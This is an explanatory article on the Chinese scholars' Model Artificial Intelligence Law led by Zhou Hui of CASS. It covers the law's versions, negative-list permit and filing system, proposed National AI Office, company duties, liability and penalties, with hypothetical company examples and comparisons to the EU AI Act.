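# Zhou Hui and the Chinese Scholars' Model Artificial Intelligence Law

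## Who is Zhou Hui, and what is the Model Artificial Intelligence Law?

The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (人工智能示范法, or "Model Law") is an unofficial proposal for a Chinese statute on artificial intelligence. Zhou Hui (周辉), a legal scholar at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), leads the group that writes it. The group published version 1.0 in August 2023 and has revised the text several times since. The Model Law's best-known proposal would require a permit from a new National AI Office to develop or offer any AI product on a published "negative list". Other products would need only registration.

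The text has no legal force, and China still has no comprehensive AI statute. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Standing Committee of the national legislature both included AI legislation in their plans for the year, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026).

### Zhou and the drafting group

Zhou works at the CASS Institute of Law. When version 1.0 appeared, he was deputy director of the institute's research office for cyber and information law and chaired a research project on AI ethics and regulation, according to *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a set of expert comments from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

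Zhou's earlier research dealt with the power of internet companies. In *技术、平台与信息* ("Technology, Platforms and Information"), he argued that a company running an online service can hold power over other private parties. Sometimes a law or a public body grants this power, but it can also come from having better technology, controlling the platform or knowing more than those parties do. One of his examples is the rulebook of Taobao, the online marketplace. Legal theory often sets public power, which belongs to the state, against private rights, which belong to everyone else, and Zhou proposed adding private power as a third element. Article 14 of version 1.0 addresses a similar worry, since it would forbid anyone to use an advantage in algorithms, data or platforms to monopolise a market or compete unfairly.

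The Model Law grew out of a CASS project that surveyed China's progress in building a system for AI ethics review and regulation. The record for version 3.0 lists thirty authors, with Zhou first, and the group extends well beyond CASS. Five of them also wrote a survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which gives their posts as doctoral candidate at the University of Hong Kong, data protection officer at a company, member of a standards laboratory at the customs administration, and assistant professors at two mainland universities.

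### What a scholars' draft can do

When the Chinese government announces that it will write a law, academics sometimes draft one first. Their version, known as a scholars' draft, is a complete bill that they offer to lawmakers as a reference. It sometimes visibly influences the official draft that the National People's Congress, the national legislature, publishes for comment, though in other cases the whole effort stalls.

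A scholars' draft can be outdated by the time legislators take it up, as happened with the law on personal information. A government office asked a team that included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua (not to be confused with Zhou Hui) to work on the subject, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The official process then stopped for years. By the time it resumed in the late 2010s, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the draft no longer fitted, and DigiChina finds little of it in the Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in 2021. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite the law as an example of experts substantially shaping Chinese legislation. Both readings may be right, since scholars can influence a statute through years of advice even if nobody uses their draft. Still, the fate of the 2005 draft suggests that a bill written in 2023 could date quickly. Zhou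 Hui's group seems to have expected this, since it numbered its text like software and announced a version 2.0 in the explanatory note to version 1.0.

The group was also writing for a field that the state had begun to regulate, though only at a fairly low legal level. Chinese law has four tiers: laws from the national legislature, administrative regulations, departmental and local regulations, and below them a mass of normative documents. In August 2023 the three main sets of AI rules all sat in the third tier, and all came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator:

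- Rules on recommendation algorithms, which select what a user sees in a feed or a shop.
- Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for deepfakes and similar synthetic media.
- Rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023.

Under these rules, providers of certain services must register details of their algorithms with the regulator before launch. A statute would rank two tiers above these rules in China's legal hierarchy. In its 2023 legislative plan, the State Council listed a draft AI law among the bills it intended to submit to the legislature's Standing Committee, and Zhou's group published its own draft within months.

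### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

Version 1.0 came out in mid-August 2023. Wang and colleagues give the date as 15 August, the day the generative AI rules took effect, while Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First "Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0 (Expert Draft)"* gives 16 August. This version was the base text, a reference for lawmakers that covered the whole field in one bill.

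Version 1.1 followed on 7 September 2023. The law firm Akin describes it in *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) as an update that specifies safety issues and the division of responsibilities.

The drafters launched version 2.0 on 16 April 2024. To do more for innovation, they added material on open-source AI and intellectual property, and tax benefits for investment in AI safety. They also added an expert ethics committee and new duties for state bodies and platform operators. CASS and the Internet Society of China hosted the launch with several leading universities, including Tsinghua and Tongji, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). The organisers planned translations into English, French and Spanish, partly so that China could learn from other countries' experience.

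Version 3.0 was formally released on 29 March 2025 at a forum of the China Law Society's association for network and information law, according to *智能向善的新解法*, a report by the journalist Yang Xingfang for the newspaper Legal Daily. The multilingual edition is dated 28 June 2025. The revision was meant to keep the law adaptable and spread its burdens more fairly. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists regular checks on whether policies still suit the technology, support for small firms, protection for whistleblowers, rights for end users and a "safe harbour" that would limit liability for generative AI.

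Version 3.0 is the latest known version, but other academics have continued to draft AI laws of their own. A competing scholars' draft appeared in March 2024, a month before version 2.0. The editors of a Beihang University journal, introducing a roundtable that included Zhou, noted that support for faster AI legislation had become mainstream among scholars, but that they still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *人工智能法*, 2024). In October 2026 Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes published another expert draft. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) presents it as partly a response to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

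### The plan and principles of version 1.0

Version 1.0 has 73 articles in seven chapters. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, arranged the English translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

| Chapter | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–14 | Purpose, scope and general principles |
| 2 | 15–22 | State support for AI |
| 3 | 23–32 | The negative list and permits |
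| 4 | 33–50 | Duties of developers and providers |
| 5 | 51–60 | Regulators, their powers and measures against foreign actors |
| 6 | 61–70 | Penalties and liability |
| 7 | 71–73 | Definitions, start date and publication of the negative list |

Article 71 of the model law defines AI broadly, as automated systems that operate with some autonomy, serve particular goals and can affect a physical or virtual environment through prediction, recommendation or decision-making. The law would cover research, supply and use of such systems inside China. Under Article 2, it would also apply to activities abroad that affect, or may affect, China's national security, its public interest or the rights of people and organisations there.

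Articles 3 to 14 set out the principles. Article 3 calls for the state to pursue development and security together and to regulate in an "inclusive and prudent" way, a phrase that gives regulators considerable discretion. Article 4 goes further than most of the others, requiring that people always be able to supervise and control AI and that its ultimate purpose be human welfare. Article 5 requires measures to keep AI and its data safe. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so the translators often had to write "safety/security". This double meaning lets a single article cover accidents, cyberattacks and threats to social stability.

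Readers of AI guidelines elsewhere would recognize the principles of openness and explainability (Article 6), responsibility for one's part in developing, supplying or using a system (Article 7), and fair treatment with attention to minors, older people and people with disabilities (Article 8). Article 9 encourages energy saving. Article 10 provides support for innovation and for sharing public computing power and data. Article 12 names the National AI Office, and Article 13 gives companies, industry bodies, the public and users a role in governance alongside the government.

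Article 14 is more specific to the Chinese system. Everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI would have to follow "socialist core values", the Communist Party's official set of social values. They could not generate content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the national image or encourages separatism. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and false and harmful information. It refers to content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, so the drafters appear to be applying existing limits on speech to AI rather than creating new ones. The article also protects trade secrets, privacy, consumers and workers.

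The general fines in Article 61 apply to breaches of Articles 34 to 51, so they do not cover these principles. The principle of human control, for instance, gets its practical force from Article 50, which would require providers of AI on the negative list to ensure that a person can intervene or take over at any time. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in the DigiChina forum, took the provisions on human control and on foundation models (broadly trained models that others can adapt to many tasks) as further evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were coming to agree about the risks of advanced AI. He added that the technical and policy work needed to put such safeguards into practice still had to be done.

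### What the state would provide

Chapter 2 covers industrial policy. Article 15 ties the law to the national AI development plan, which the State Council adopted in 2017. Provincial governments would have to include AI in their own economic plans. The remaining articles deal with what an AI industry needs.

Under Article 16, the state would issue measures for supplying public computing resources, build platforms for sharing them and improve how it allocates them. The article also encourages universities and companies to build their own infrastructure and open-source platforms, and to trade computing capacity on a market. This could matter a lot to a university laboratory or small company that cannot afford its own data centre, but the drafters do not specify who would get access or at what price.

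Article 17 supports new algorithms and stronger legal protection for foundation models. Article 18 provides for general and specialised databases and a larger supply of public data for AI applications, and Article 19 calls for pilot projects in key industries. Article 20 covers training, including AI degree programmes, recognition of AI as a major academic discipline, and new ways of evaluating and rewarding researchers.

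Under Article 21, money would come from private capital and government investment funds. Local authorities and ministries would steer the government funds towards core areas of AI. Under Article 22, government agencies, public institutions and state-owned enterprises would pilot AI in public services and give priority to "safe/secure and reliable" products when they buy. This preference is probably the chapter's most practical link between promotion and safety, because it would give suppliers a commercial reason to show that their products are safe, even where no permit is required.

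Most of the chapter is encouragement, however. It has no budget or deadlines, and a company could hardly sue over an article in which the state merely "supports" or "encourages" something. The permit rules in Chapter 3, by contrast, include conditions, forms and time limits. Version 2.0's tax benefits for safety investment were a step towards firmer commitments.

### Cooperation and retaliation

Article 11 of Version 1.0 would also have China take an active part in writing international AI rules and standards, seek mutual recognition of such rules with other countries, and promote a widely accepted framework for governing AI. With mutual recognition, companies might not have to prove the same thing to several regulators.

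Under Article 60, if another country or region imposed discriminatory bans or restrictions on China in AI research, investment or trade, China could take reciprocal measures. The article does not define "discriminatory" or name the body that would decide, and it sets no limit on the response beyond "the actual situation". Article 59 applies to foreign organisations and individuals. If their AI activities harmed Chinese citizens' rights, national security or the public interest, the national regulator could list them publicly and restrict or ban their AI work in China.

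The two positions are compatible, since a country can offer recognition to countries that return it and restrict those that restrict it. Article 60 would be easier to act on, though, because China could use it without another country's agreement, which mutual recognition under Article 11 requires.

Article 11 cannot be an echo of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, the country's broad statement of how it thinks the world should govern AI, because China launched the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023, two months after version 1.0. The two texts share a slogan, 智能向善 (roughly "AI for good"), which appears in Article 4 of version 1.0 and which Yang identifies as a central aim of the Initiative. The Initiative could have influenced the later versions, but the drafters' published summaries of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and of version 3.0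 present the texts as contributions to a global discussion and don't mention the Initiative.

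## Which AI would need a government permit, and who would grant it?

Article 23 of version 1.0 would require permits for products and services on the negative list, and filing, a form of registration, for the rest. The national regulator would lead the writing of the list and update it periodically. Version 1.0 does not propose any products or services for the list.

Negative lists are already common in Chinese economic regulation. China's market-access list covers industries where investment is either prohibited or needs a permit, and all businesses may enter the rest on equal terms, according to the National Development and Reform Commission's *《市场准入负面清单（2025 年版）》有关情况的说明* (2025). The Model Law's list has no prohibited category, and Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer who commented on version 1.0 for DigiChina, pointed out that the law contains no list of banned applications. So even a very risky type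 of product could, in principle, get a permit.

### How a product would get onto the list

Article 23 gives the regulator two criteria: how important the AI is to economic and social development, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used it. Harm includes damage to national security, the public interest, the economic order and the rights of people and organisations. Software that runs a power grid would probably rank high on both, and a photo filter would rank low.

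The wording closely follows Article 21 of China's Data Security Law of 2021, which uses almost the same test to classify data. That origin may explain a weakness in the harm test, which does not clearly cover harm from an AI system's own errors. Data mostly do harm when someone steals, alters or abuses them, but a hiring model can reject qualified women, or a vehicle can misread a junction, without anyone attacking or misusing it. The regulator might still list such systems because of their importance, since the drafters set no thresholds and do not explain how to weigh importance against harm.

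### Applying for a permit

Suppose a company called Linhe wants to build AI that balances supply and demand on a provincial power grid, and the regulator has put such systems on the negative list. Under Article 24, Linhe would need a permit before starting research and development. Some accounts of the Model Law place this requirement too late. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), which treats the negative list as the draft's most notable feature, describes it as a list of models that need permission before deployment.

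Linhe knows what it is building, but a university group might train a general forecasting model and discover a year later that it works well for grid control. The list would consist of products and services, and the drafters do not explain when research on a general model would count as research on a listed product.

Article 25 sets the conditions for a permit. Linhe would have to be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. A foreign company could not apply directly, though it could presumably use a Chinese subsidiary with a Chinese head, because the article does not limit foreign ownership. Linhe would also need:

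- dedicated staff with expertise in quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance;
- working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review;
- technical safeguards, and an emergency plan suited to the risks;
- suitable premises, equipment and funding.

The application (Article 26) would include evidence on these points, a catalogue of technical documents, a summary of the logs for technical safeguards, and a safety assessment. Some of this paperwork suits a finished product better than a research proposal. Linhe can hardly produce logs for a system it is not yet allowed to build, so it would presumably have to submit plans or records from earlier work.

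If the regulator accepted the application on 1 March, it would have 10 working days for a preliminary review of the documents. It could ask Linhe to correct or complete them, and it would treat the application as withdrawn if Linhe failed to do so without good reason. If the documents were complete, the regulator would have to decide within 45 days of acceptance, so by 15 April if these are calendar days. In the Chinese text, both periods run from acceptance, so the preliminary review appears to fall within the 45 days. The head of the regulator could approve a 10-day extension, to 25 April, and the regulator would have to give Linhe the reasons. It would also have to give written reasons for refusing a permit. Article 27 has no rule for a missed deadline, and Article 24 bans work without a permit, so Linhe would have to keep waiting if the decision was late.

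The permit would state how long it lasts and what it covers, and Linhe would have to display the permit number prominently on the product (Article 30). Linhe could apply for renewal six months before the permit expired. It would need to apply again if it went beyond the permit's scope, or if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changed the risks (Article 29).

If Linhe had a permit for software that forecasts demand and then let the software switch power stations on and off, the risks would obviously have changed. Routine updates to the underlying model are harder to judge, because even an update that fixes a fault might alter the risks. The drafters do not specify how large a change must be to require a fresh application, or whether the company or the regulator decides. An application could take up to 55 days, so a cautious company might delay useful safety fixes while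 it waited for approval.

The regulator could suspend the permit if Linhe broke the law and then had a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties (Article 28). It could revoke the permit if Linhe missed the deadline for fixing the problems, or had another incident or penalty after the suspension.

### Filing, and the fine for having no permit

For AI outside the negative list, the procedure in Articles 44 and 45 is much lighter.

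| | Permit | Filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers and providers of listed AI | Providers of all other AI |
| When | Before research or supply begins | Within 10 working days of launch |
| What the authority checks | Whether the applicant meets the conditions | Whether the documents are complete |
| Time for the authority to act | 45 days, with a possible 10 more | 30 working days |

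A provider would file its contact details, the product's name and field of use, the types of algorithm in it, and its own safety assessment. The authority would then issue a filing number and publish it. If documents were missing, it would have 10 working days to ask for them. The product would already be on the market by then, so the authority could not use the filing process to block its launch. A laboratory that only did research on unlisted AI would not have to file, because Article 44 applies to providers.

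The National Development and Reform Commission explains that China's market-access rules expressly forbid officials to turn filing into a disguised permit. Version 1.0 has no such ban, though Article 45 gives officials little discretion to reject a complete filing.

The lighter track would still cover a very large number of products. Version 1.0 defines AI so broadly that even a small online shop might have to file for the tool that recommends its goods. Under the narrower rules already in force, companies had registered more than 2,500 algorithms and generative AI services by August 2024, according to Wang and colleagues. Extending registration to nearly all AI could create a lot of paperwork for low-risk products.

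The penalty for working on listed AI without a permit, or beyond its scope, is in Article 63. The regulator would order the company to stop and could fine it up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. If Linhe had a turnover of 2 billion yuan, the maximum would be 80 million yuan:

2,000,000,000 × 0.04 = 80,000,000

Under Article 63, a start-up with no revenue in the previous year would face a maximum fine of zero, even if it had plenty of investors' money. Unlike the general penalty clause in Article 61, Article 63 has no fixed sum as an alternative. The order to stop would be the article's only sanction against such a company.

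Article 63 also cites the wrong article. It refers to a breach of Article 32, which lets people ask the regulator to clarify doubts about listed AI, but the ban on unlicensed work is in Article 24. The Chinese original in DigiChina's publication has the same error, so it did not come from the translation. The intended meaning is clear enough because Article 63 then describes work without a permit, but a legislature would need to correct the reference before anyone relied on it to impose a fine.

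### The National AI Office

Article 12 puts a National AI Office in charge of both developing and managing AI. The body that decided on Linhe's permit would also be responsible for helping the AI industry grow. This could make it better informed about the technology, but also more reluctant to refuse an important company. Provinces and major cities would have their own AI authorities, but the national regulator would issue permits. Filings under Article 44 would go to the "competent authority", a looser term that might include local offices.

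Under Article 51, the national regulator would write rules, organise standard-setting, and arrange monitoring and audits. It would also run systems for risk warnings and emergencies, handle complaints and investigate violations. Article 53 would require it to set clear time limits for permits, filings and security reviews.

The drafters wanted a single office to prevent what Chinese officials and scholars call "nine dragons governing water", where several agencies claim authority over the same subject. Mingli Shi, writing in the DigiChina forum, doubted that a new office would be enough. China's privacy law already makes the Cyberspace Administration the coordinator, yet the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and sector regulators still share supervision. Shi argued that the new office would need explicit powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and that the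 AI law would also have to limit the powers of existing agencies.

Version 1.0 goes a fair way towards meeting Shi's first condition by giving the regulator power to make rules, investigate and impose fines. It does little to meet the second, because Article 12 tells other departments to cooperate "based on their respective responsibilities", which leaves those responsibilities unchanged. Linhe might hold a permit from the National AI Office and still face separate demands from the energy regulator and the Cyberspace Administration. Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the forum, thought that drawing the new regulator's boundaries would require deciding which AI harms are too new for existing laws to deal with.

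Linhe might need a security review as well as a permit. Article 52 requires this review for AI research or services that affect, or may affect, national security, whether or not the product is on the negative list. The article leaves the procedure to other national rules and does not name the reviewing body. The review decision is final, which appears to rule out an appeal.

Articles 23 and 59 use the term "negative list" for different things. The Article 23 list would contain types of product that a company could apply for permission to work on, while the Article 59 list would name particular foreign organisations and individuals considered harmful, in order to restrict or ban their AI work. Article 59 has no procedure for getting off the list. Using the same term for both is likely to cause confusion, and a separate name for the Article 59 blacklist would be an easy improvement.

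### How the EU's AI Act differs

Jason Zhou of Concordia AI saw some resemblance between the negative list and the EU's AI Act, because both impose stricter rules on riskier systems. The EU adopted the final Act in June 2024, ten months after version 1.0 of the Model Law appeared, and the two differ in several important ways.

The Act bans some uses of AI, though many of the bans have exceptions. The banned uses include building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet, and using biometric data to infer sensitive characteristics, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act. The next category, high-risk systems, must meet mandatory requirements before going on the market. Some of these systems are parts of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Others have uses that could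 threaten people's rights, such as hiring or detecting cheating in exams. The Act also has transparency rules for certain systems and separate rules for general-purpose models.

*The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (2025) points out that the Act exempts AI used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) also exempts most research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Version 1.0, by contrast, would require approval before work on a listed product could begin.

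European governments do not generally issue permits for high-risk AI either. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess for themselves whether the systems meet the requirements. Independent organisations called notified bodies check some others, including certain biometric systems and many medical devices. If Linhe's software served as a safety component of a European power grid, it would count as high-risk, but Linhe could develop it without a permit, assess it itself and put it on the market.

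In the EU, authorities in each member state handle most enforcement, and a central AI Office covers general-purpose models. Member states were supposed to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week before the deadline some had not formally done so. A single Chinese office would avoid that delay, but it would have far more to do, since it would have to examine every permit application before work could start.

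### The objection that nobody knows what is on the list

The EU's legislators listed the high-risk uses in annexes to the Act. The European Commission can amend the list of stand-alone uses, but companies could read the original list and lobby over each entry before the Act took effect. Chinese companies reading version 1.0 of the model law, by contrast, could not tell whether they would need a permit.

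Jason Zhou and Shi both considered this the main uncertainty in the proposal. Zhou wrote that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on what the list contained, and that writing it would be a challenging task for regulators. He also noted that the drafters had not explained how the list would relate to the science ministry's existing ethics reviews. Shi warned that a long, broad or vague list could hold back the progress the drafters wanted to protect. Shi overstated the problem slightly by finding no criteria in the draft. Article 23 has two, but they are so general that a regulator could use them to justify a very short or very long list.

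Zhou reports that the drafters' explanatory note defends the list as a way to balance safety and development while keeping safety as the bottom line. Wang and colleagues, who helped write version 3.0, add that the two tracks concentrate oversight where it is most needed and leave less sensitive products with very little administrative work. Johanna Costigan writes in the DigiChina forum that Wang Jun, a drafter of version 1.0, argued that clear obligations would improve the business environment.

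These are decent reasons for having a list, but they do not answer the objection. Wang Jun's argument strengthens it, because obligations are hardly clear to a company that does not know whether they apply. Still, one advantage of leaving the entries to a regulator is that it can change them as the technology changes, without waiting for the legislature.

Article 73 would give Linhe time to prepare an application, because the regulator would have to publish the first list at least six months before the law took effect. Later changes are a bigger problem, because the regulator would only have to publish them promptly, with no minimum notice, and version 1.0 has no transition period for products already on sale. If the regulator added medical diagnosis software to the list, a company that had lawfully filed such a product might have to withdraw it until it got a permit. A short grace period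 and a duty to consult companies and the public before each revision could have fixed this.

### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

The drafters kept the negative list in both later versions. The official record of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* describes a system of licensing and registration based on it. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reports that version 2.0 clearly separates permits from registration to keep excessive compliance burdens from disrupting companies' business plans. Version 1.0 already had both tracks, so version 2.0 seems to have clarified the boundary between them rather than added a new mechanism. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the drafters of version 2.0 included government advisers on AI legislation, so at least some people close to the official process were willing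 to publicly back a permit system.

The drafters also kept the idea of a central regulator in version 2.0. Zhang Linghan's rival draft of March 2024 ("the Zhang draft") has neither a negative list nor a new AI agency, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

Version 3.0 still has permits for high-risk applications, and the newsletter's AI Safety in China issue on that version found no major refinement of the earlier safety proposals. The official record by Zhou and colleagues calls for supervisory bodies with technical expertise, which a regulator would need to judge an application like Linhe's. Article 24 of version 3.0 would require the government to assess existing rules and change or abolish those that hinder innovation or compromise safety. If that duty extended to the negative list, the regulator would have a reason to remove products as well as add them.

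## What would developers and providers owe, and what if they failed?

Most companies would not need a permit under version 1.0, but all would have duties under Chapter 4 (Articles 33 to 50). The drafters divided these duties between developers, who only research and build AI, and providers, who offer it commercially or to the public. Qiheng Chen, writing in the DigiChina forum, saw this as a major improvement over China's generative AI rules, which treat both groups as service providers.

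Suppose a company called Songyuan trains a model that finds tumours in chest scans. Another company, Anbei, uses the model in a service it sells to hospitals, and two other providers do the same. Eight months after launch, Anbei's engineers notice that the model often misses small tumours in images from one make of scanner.

### Duties before the defect appeared

Under Article 33, both companies would have to carry out security tests before anyone used the system, and keep records good enough to trace a fault to its source. Article 37 would require Songyuan to guard against bias when preparing data, designing the model and testing it, and Anbei to monitor the service's inputs and outputs for bias. If the model did badly on women because the training set contained too few of their scans, the failure would be primarily Songyuan's.

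Article 38 requires both companies to manage risks. Anbei would have to assess them before launch and during use, and keep the records for at least three years. Songyuan would have to help by sharing its own risk records, unless this would expose trade secrets. Chen thought such duties would stop developers from using contract terms or claims of business secrecy to escape responsibility. That seems too optimistic, because the trade secrets exception gives Songyuan a reason to withhold information Anbei needs, such as details of its training images.

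The article also appears to contain a drafting error. Its paragraph on developers repeats the three-year rule but refers to providers again, in both the Chinese and English texts that DigiChina published. Read literally, it does not set how long Songyuan must keep its records.

As the provider, Anbei would also have to keep automatic logs, train its staff and protect the service against attacks (Article 47). At least once every two years, it would have to audit the service's input data, model and outputs for compliance with the law (Article 46). The article does not require an outside auditor or a report to the regulator. The defect came to light after eight months, quite possibly before the first audit, so Anbei's everyday monitoring would matter more than the audit.

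If the regulator had put scan-reading software on the negative list, both companies would also need technical documentation, a quality management system and safety assessments (Articles 42 and 50). Anbei would also have to meet Article 50's human takeover rule, which a radiologist with the power to overrule the software would satisfy. But a radiologist who looked only at the scans the software had flagged would never see the tumours it missed, and so would not know when to step in.

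### What happens when Anbei finds the defect

Article 34 sets out a chain of notices:

1. Anbei must act immediately to remedy the problem, for example by no longer accepting images from that scanner.
2. It must notify Songyuan promptly.
3. Songyuan must immediately assess whether the problem arose during research and development.
4. If it did, Songyuan must immediately warn the other two providers, and suspend or withdraw the product until someone has solved the problem.
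5. The other providers must act immediately to control the risk in their own services.

If the defect had caused a "security incident", a term that version 1.0 does not define, Anbei would also have to inform users and report to the authorities, explaining what happened, how far the effects had spread, what the company had done in response and how users could limit the damage. It could decide not to tell users if its measures effectively prevented real harm, though the national regulator could overrule that decision. If Anbei's engineers found the defect in a routine check and nobody had been hurt, the company could reasonably argue that there had been no incident to report.

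The chain is one of the better parts of the draft, because the other two providers would get a warning even if their contracts with Songyuan did not promise one. Its weak point is the third step, where Songyuan judges its own model. If Songyuan concluded that Anbei's image processing had caused the errors, it would not have to warn anyone, and Article 34 does not require it to show its assessment to the regulator. Songyuan might also be unable to withdraw the product, because it could cut off providers that use the model through its servers but could not switch off copies that providers run themselves.

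### Extra duties for foundation models

Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models. They would have to manage risks to national security, the public interest, individual rights and the economic order, and set up systems for managing their models and data. They would also have to write fair rules for the companies that build on their models, help those companies comply with the law, and stop serving any that seriously broke it. Each developer would have to publish a social responsibility report every year and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise its work on the model.

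Jason Zhou read Article 43 as part of the drafters' response to frontier risks, meaning the dangers of the most advanced models. He said the outside body would write the yearly report, but the article gives that job to the developer. A company is likely to be less critical of its own conduct than outsiders would be.

The article's wording suggests that the drafters also had market power in mind. Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law already requires large internet platforms to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, write fair rules, stop serving serious offenders and publish social responsibility reports. The drafters seem to have adapted this list for companies whose models other businesses depend on. Chen likewise thought the draft recognised such companies as gatekeepers.

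In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024), an article on how these companies govern safety risks as platforms, Zhou Hui argued that their internal governance lacks authority and representativeness, their ethical rules are too abstract and they tend to favour their own interests. An outside body could counter that self-interest only if it had some independence and power. Article 43 does not establish who would appoint the body's members, what information they could demand or whether they could stop a project.

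The article is a weak safeguard against frontier risk. Version 1.0 does not define a foundation model or set a capability threshold, so a university with a small language model might need the same supervisory body as the largest laboratory. It also does not require tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Its definition of a developer covers only those who research and build AI, so a company that trains a model and also runs a chatbot on it is a provider, and might argue that Article 43 does not apply to it. The drafters can hardly have intended this, because it would exempt many of the most important companies.

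Article 90 of Version 3.0 defines a foundation model as one that serves general purposes, supports a wide range of other services and was trained using more than a certain amount of computing power (quoted in full in Kazeeva, 2026, *Perspectives for Open Source AI*). The national regulator would set and regularly update this threshold, partly in floating-point operations, a count of the calculations involved.

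Regulators can measure computing power more easily than capability, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Kazeeva notes that Chinese developers short of advanced chips have found ways to train models more efficiently. An efficient model could fall below the threshold while performing as well as larger ones.

### What users and injured people could claim

Before the hospital's radiologists first used the service, Anbei would have to tell them the service's purpose, basic principles and main way of working, their rights, and its permit or filing details (Article 35). Providers of services that interact with people would have to tell them they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious from the setting. They would also have to label deepfakes and similar synthetic content.

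Article 36 covers AI that greatly affects a person's rights and interests. Users could ask the provider how the system reached its decisions, and complain if the explanation was unreasonable. The provider could consider the risks, the setting and the state of the technology when answering, so Anbei might give only a general explanation if nobody in the industry could give a better one.

The patient may have no such right. Version 1.0 defines users as the people or organisations that use AI, which here means the hospital. A job applicant whose CV an employer's software rejects would be in the same position. Article 24 of the existing Personal Information Protection Law partly fills this gap by letting individuals demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them. But Hunter Dorwart, in the DigiChina forum, knew of no case in which the authorities had enforced that law's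 provisions on automated decisions.

Patients would fare better on compensation, because Article 66 covers affected people as well as users. If the model missed a patient's tumour and the delay in treatment caused harm, Anbei or Songyuan would be liable where it had failed in its duties under the law, unless it could prove it was not at fault. Anbei would struggle to prove this if it had ignored its engineers' warning for months. Songyuan might succeed if it had tested the model properly and nobody had told it about the defect.

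This reversal of the burden of proof makes sense because the companies hold the logs and test results. But it may help the patient less than it seems to, because the patient would apparently still have to show that a company had breached a duty, and the evidence would often be in those same records. The court would base compensation on the patient's loss or the company's gain, or on the circumstances if it could not determine either.

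The reversal would apply to every kind of AI. According to Wang and colleagues, the Zhang draft would use it only for "critical AI", such as systems with a major effect on infrastructure or individual rights. People harmed by other AI would have to prove fault.

Few patients could afford to fight such a case alone. Under Article 67, state prosecutors, certain consumer organisations and bodies chosen by the regulator could sue when someone provided AI unlawfully and infringed many people's rights. The article refers only to providing AI, so it seems to allow a suit against Anbei but perhaps not Songyuan, even if Songyuan caused the defect.

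### Penalties and how to avoid them

For an ordinary breach, Article 61 would have the regulator order corrections, issue a warning, confiscate illegal gains and order the company to suspend or end the service. If the company refused to correct the problem, the regulator could fine it up to 1 million yuan and fine the managers and staff directly responsible 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each.

In serious cases, the maximum for the company rises to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the range for individuals to between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. The company could also lose its business licence. Article 61 does not specify which of the two company limits applies. They are equal at a revenue of 1.25 billion yuan:

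50,000,000 ÷ 0.04 = 1,250,000,000

For a smaller company, the fixed sum is higher. If Anbei had a revenue of 300 million yuan, 4% would be only 12 million.

These penalties cover Articles 34 to 51, which leaves out the duty to test in Article 33. This is probably a numbering error, because the companies' duties run from Article 33 to Article 50, and Article 51 lists the regulator's tasks. As the text stands, Songyuan could skip the Article 33 tests without risking a general fine, unless other national rules required a safety assessment. Article 39 would then oblige Songyuan to carry out that assessment. A patient claiming compensation could still cite the failure to test.

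When setting a fine, the regulator would consider whether the company had acted deliberately, limited the damage, notified the authorities and followed recognised standards (Article 62). Anbei would therefore have a financial reason to report the defect early, even if it doubted that an incident had occurred.

Companies could sometimes avoid a penalty. Article 55 requires the regulator to list minor offences that it will handle with criticism and guidance. Article 56 provides for a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under supervision and may face reduced liability. The regulator would write the entry conditions and decide how much protection participants received.

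Article 69 is the most generous. If an evaluation found a company's compliance system effective, the authorities would treat its breach as minor and exempt the company from punishment. In criminal cases, prosecutors could decide not to prosecute or could recommend a lighter sentence. Wang and colleagues defend such exemptions as a way to let developers innovate without disproportionate fear of punishment. But the administrative exemption applies however serious the breach is, and the article does not name the evaluator. Anbei could perhaps ignore the missed tumours for six months, build an effective compliance system once investigators arrived, and escape a fine of up to 50 million yuan. It would still have to compensate the patients, since Article 69 covers only administrative and criminal liability.

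### Overlap with data protection law

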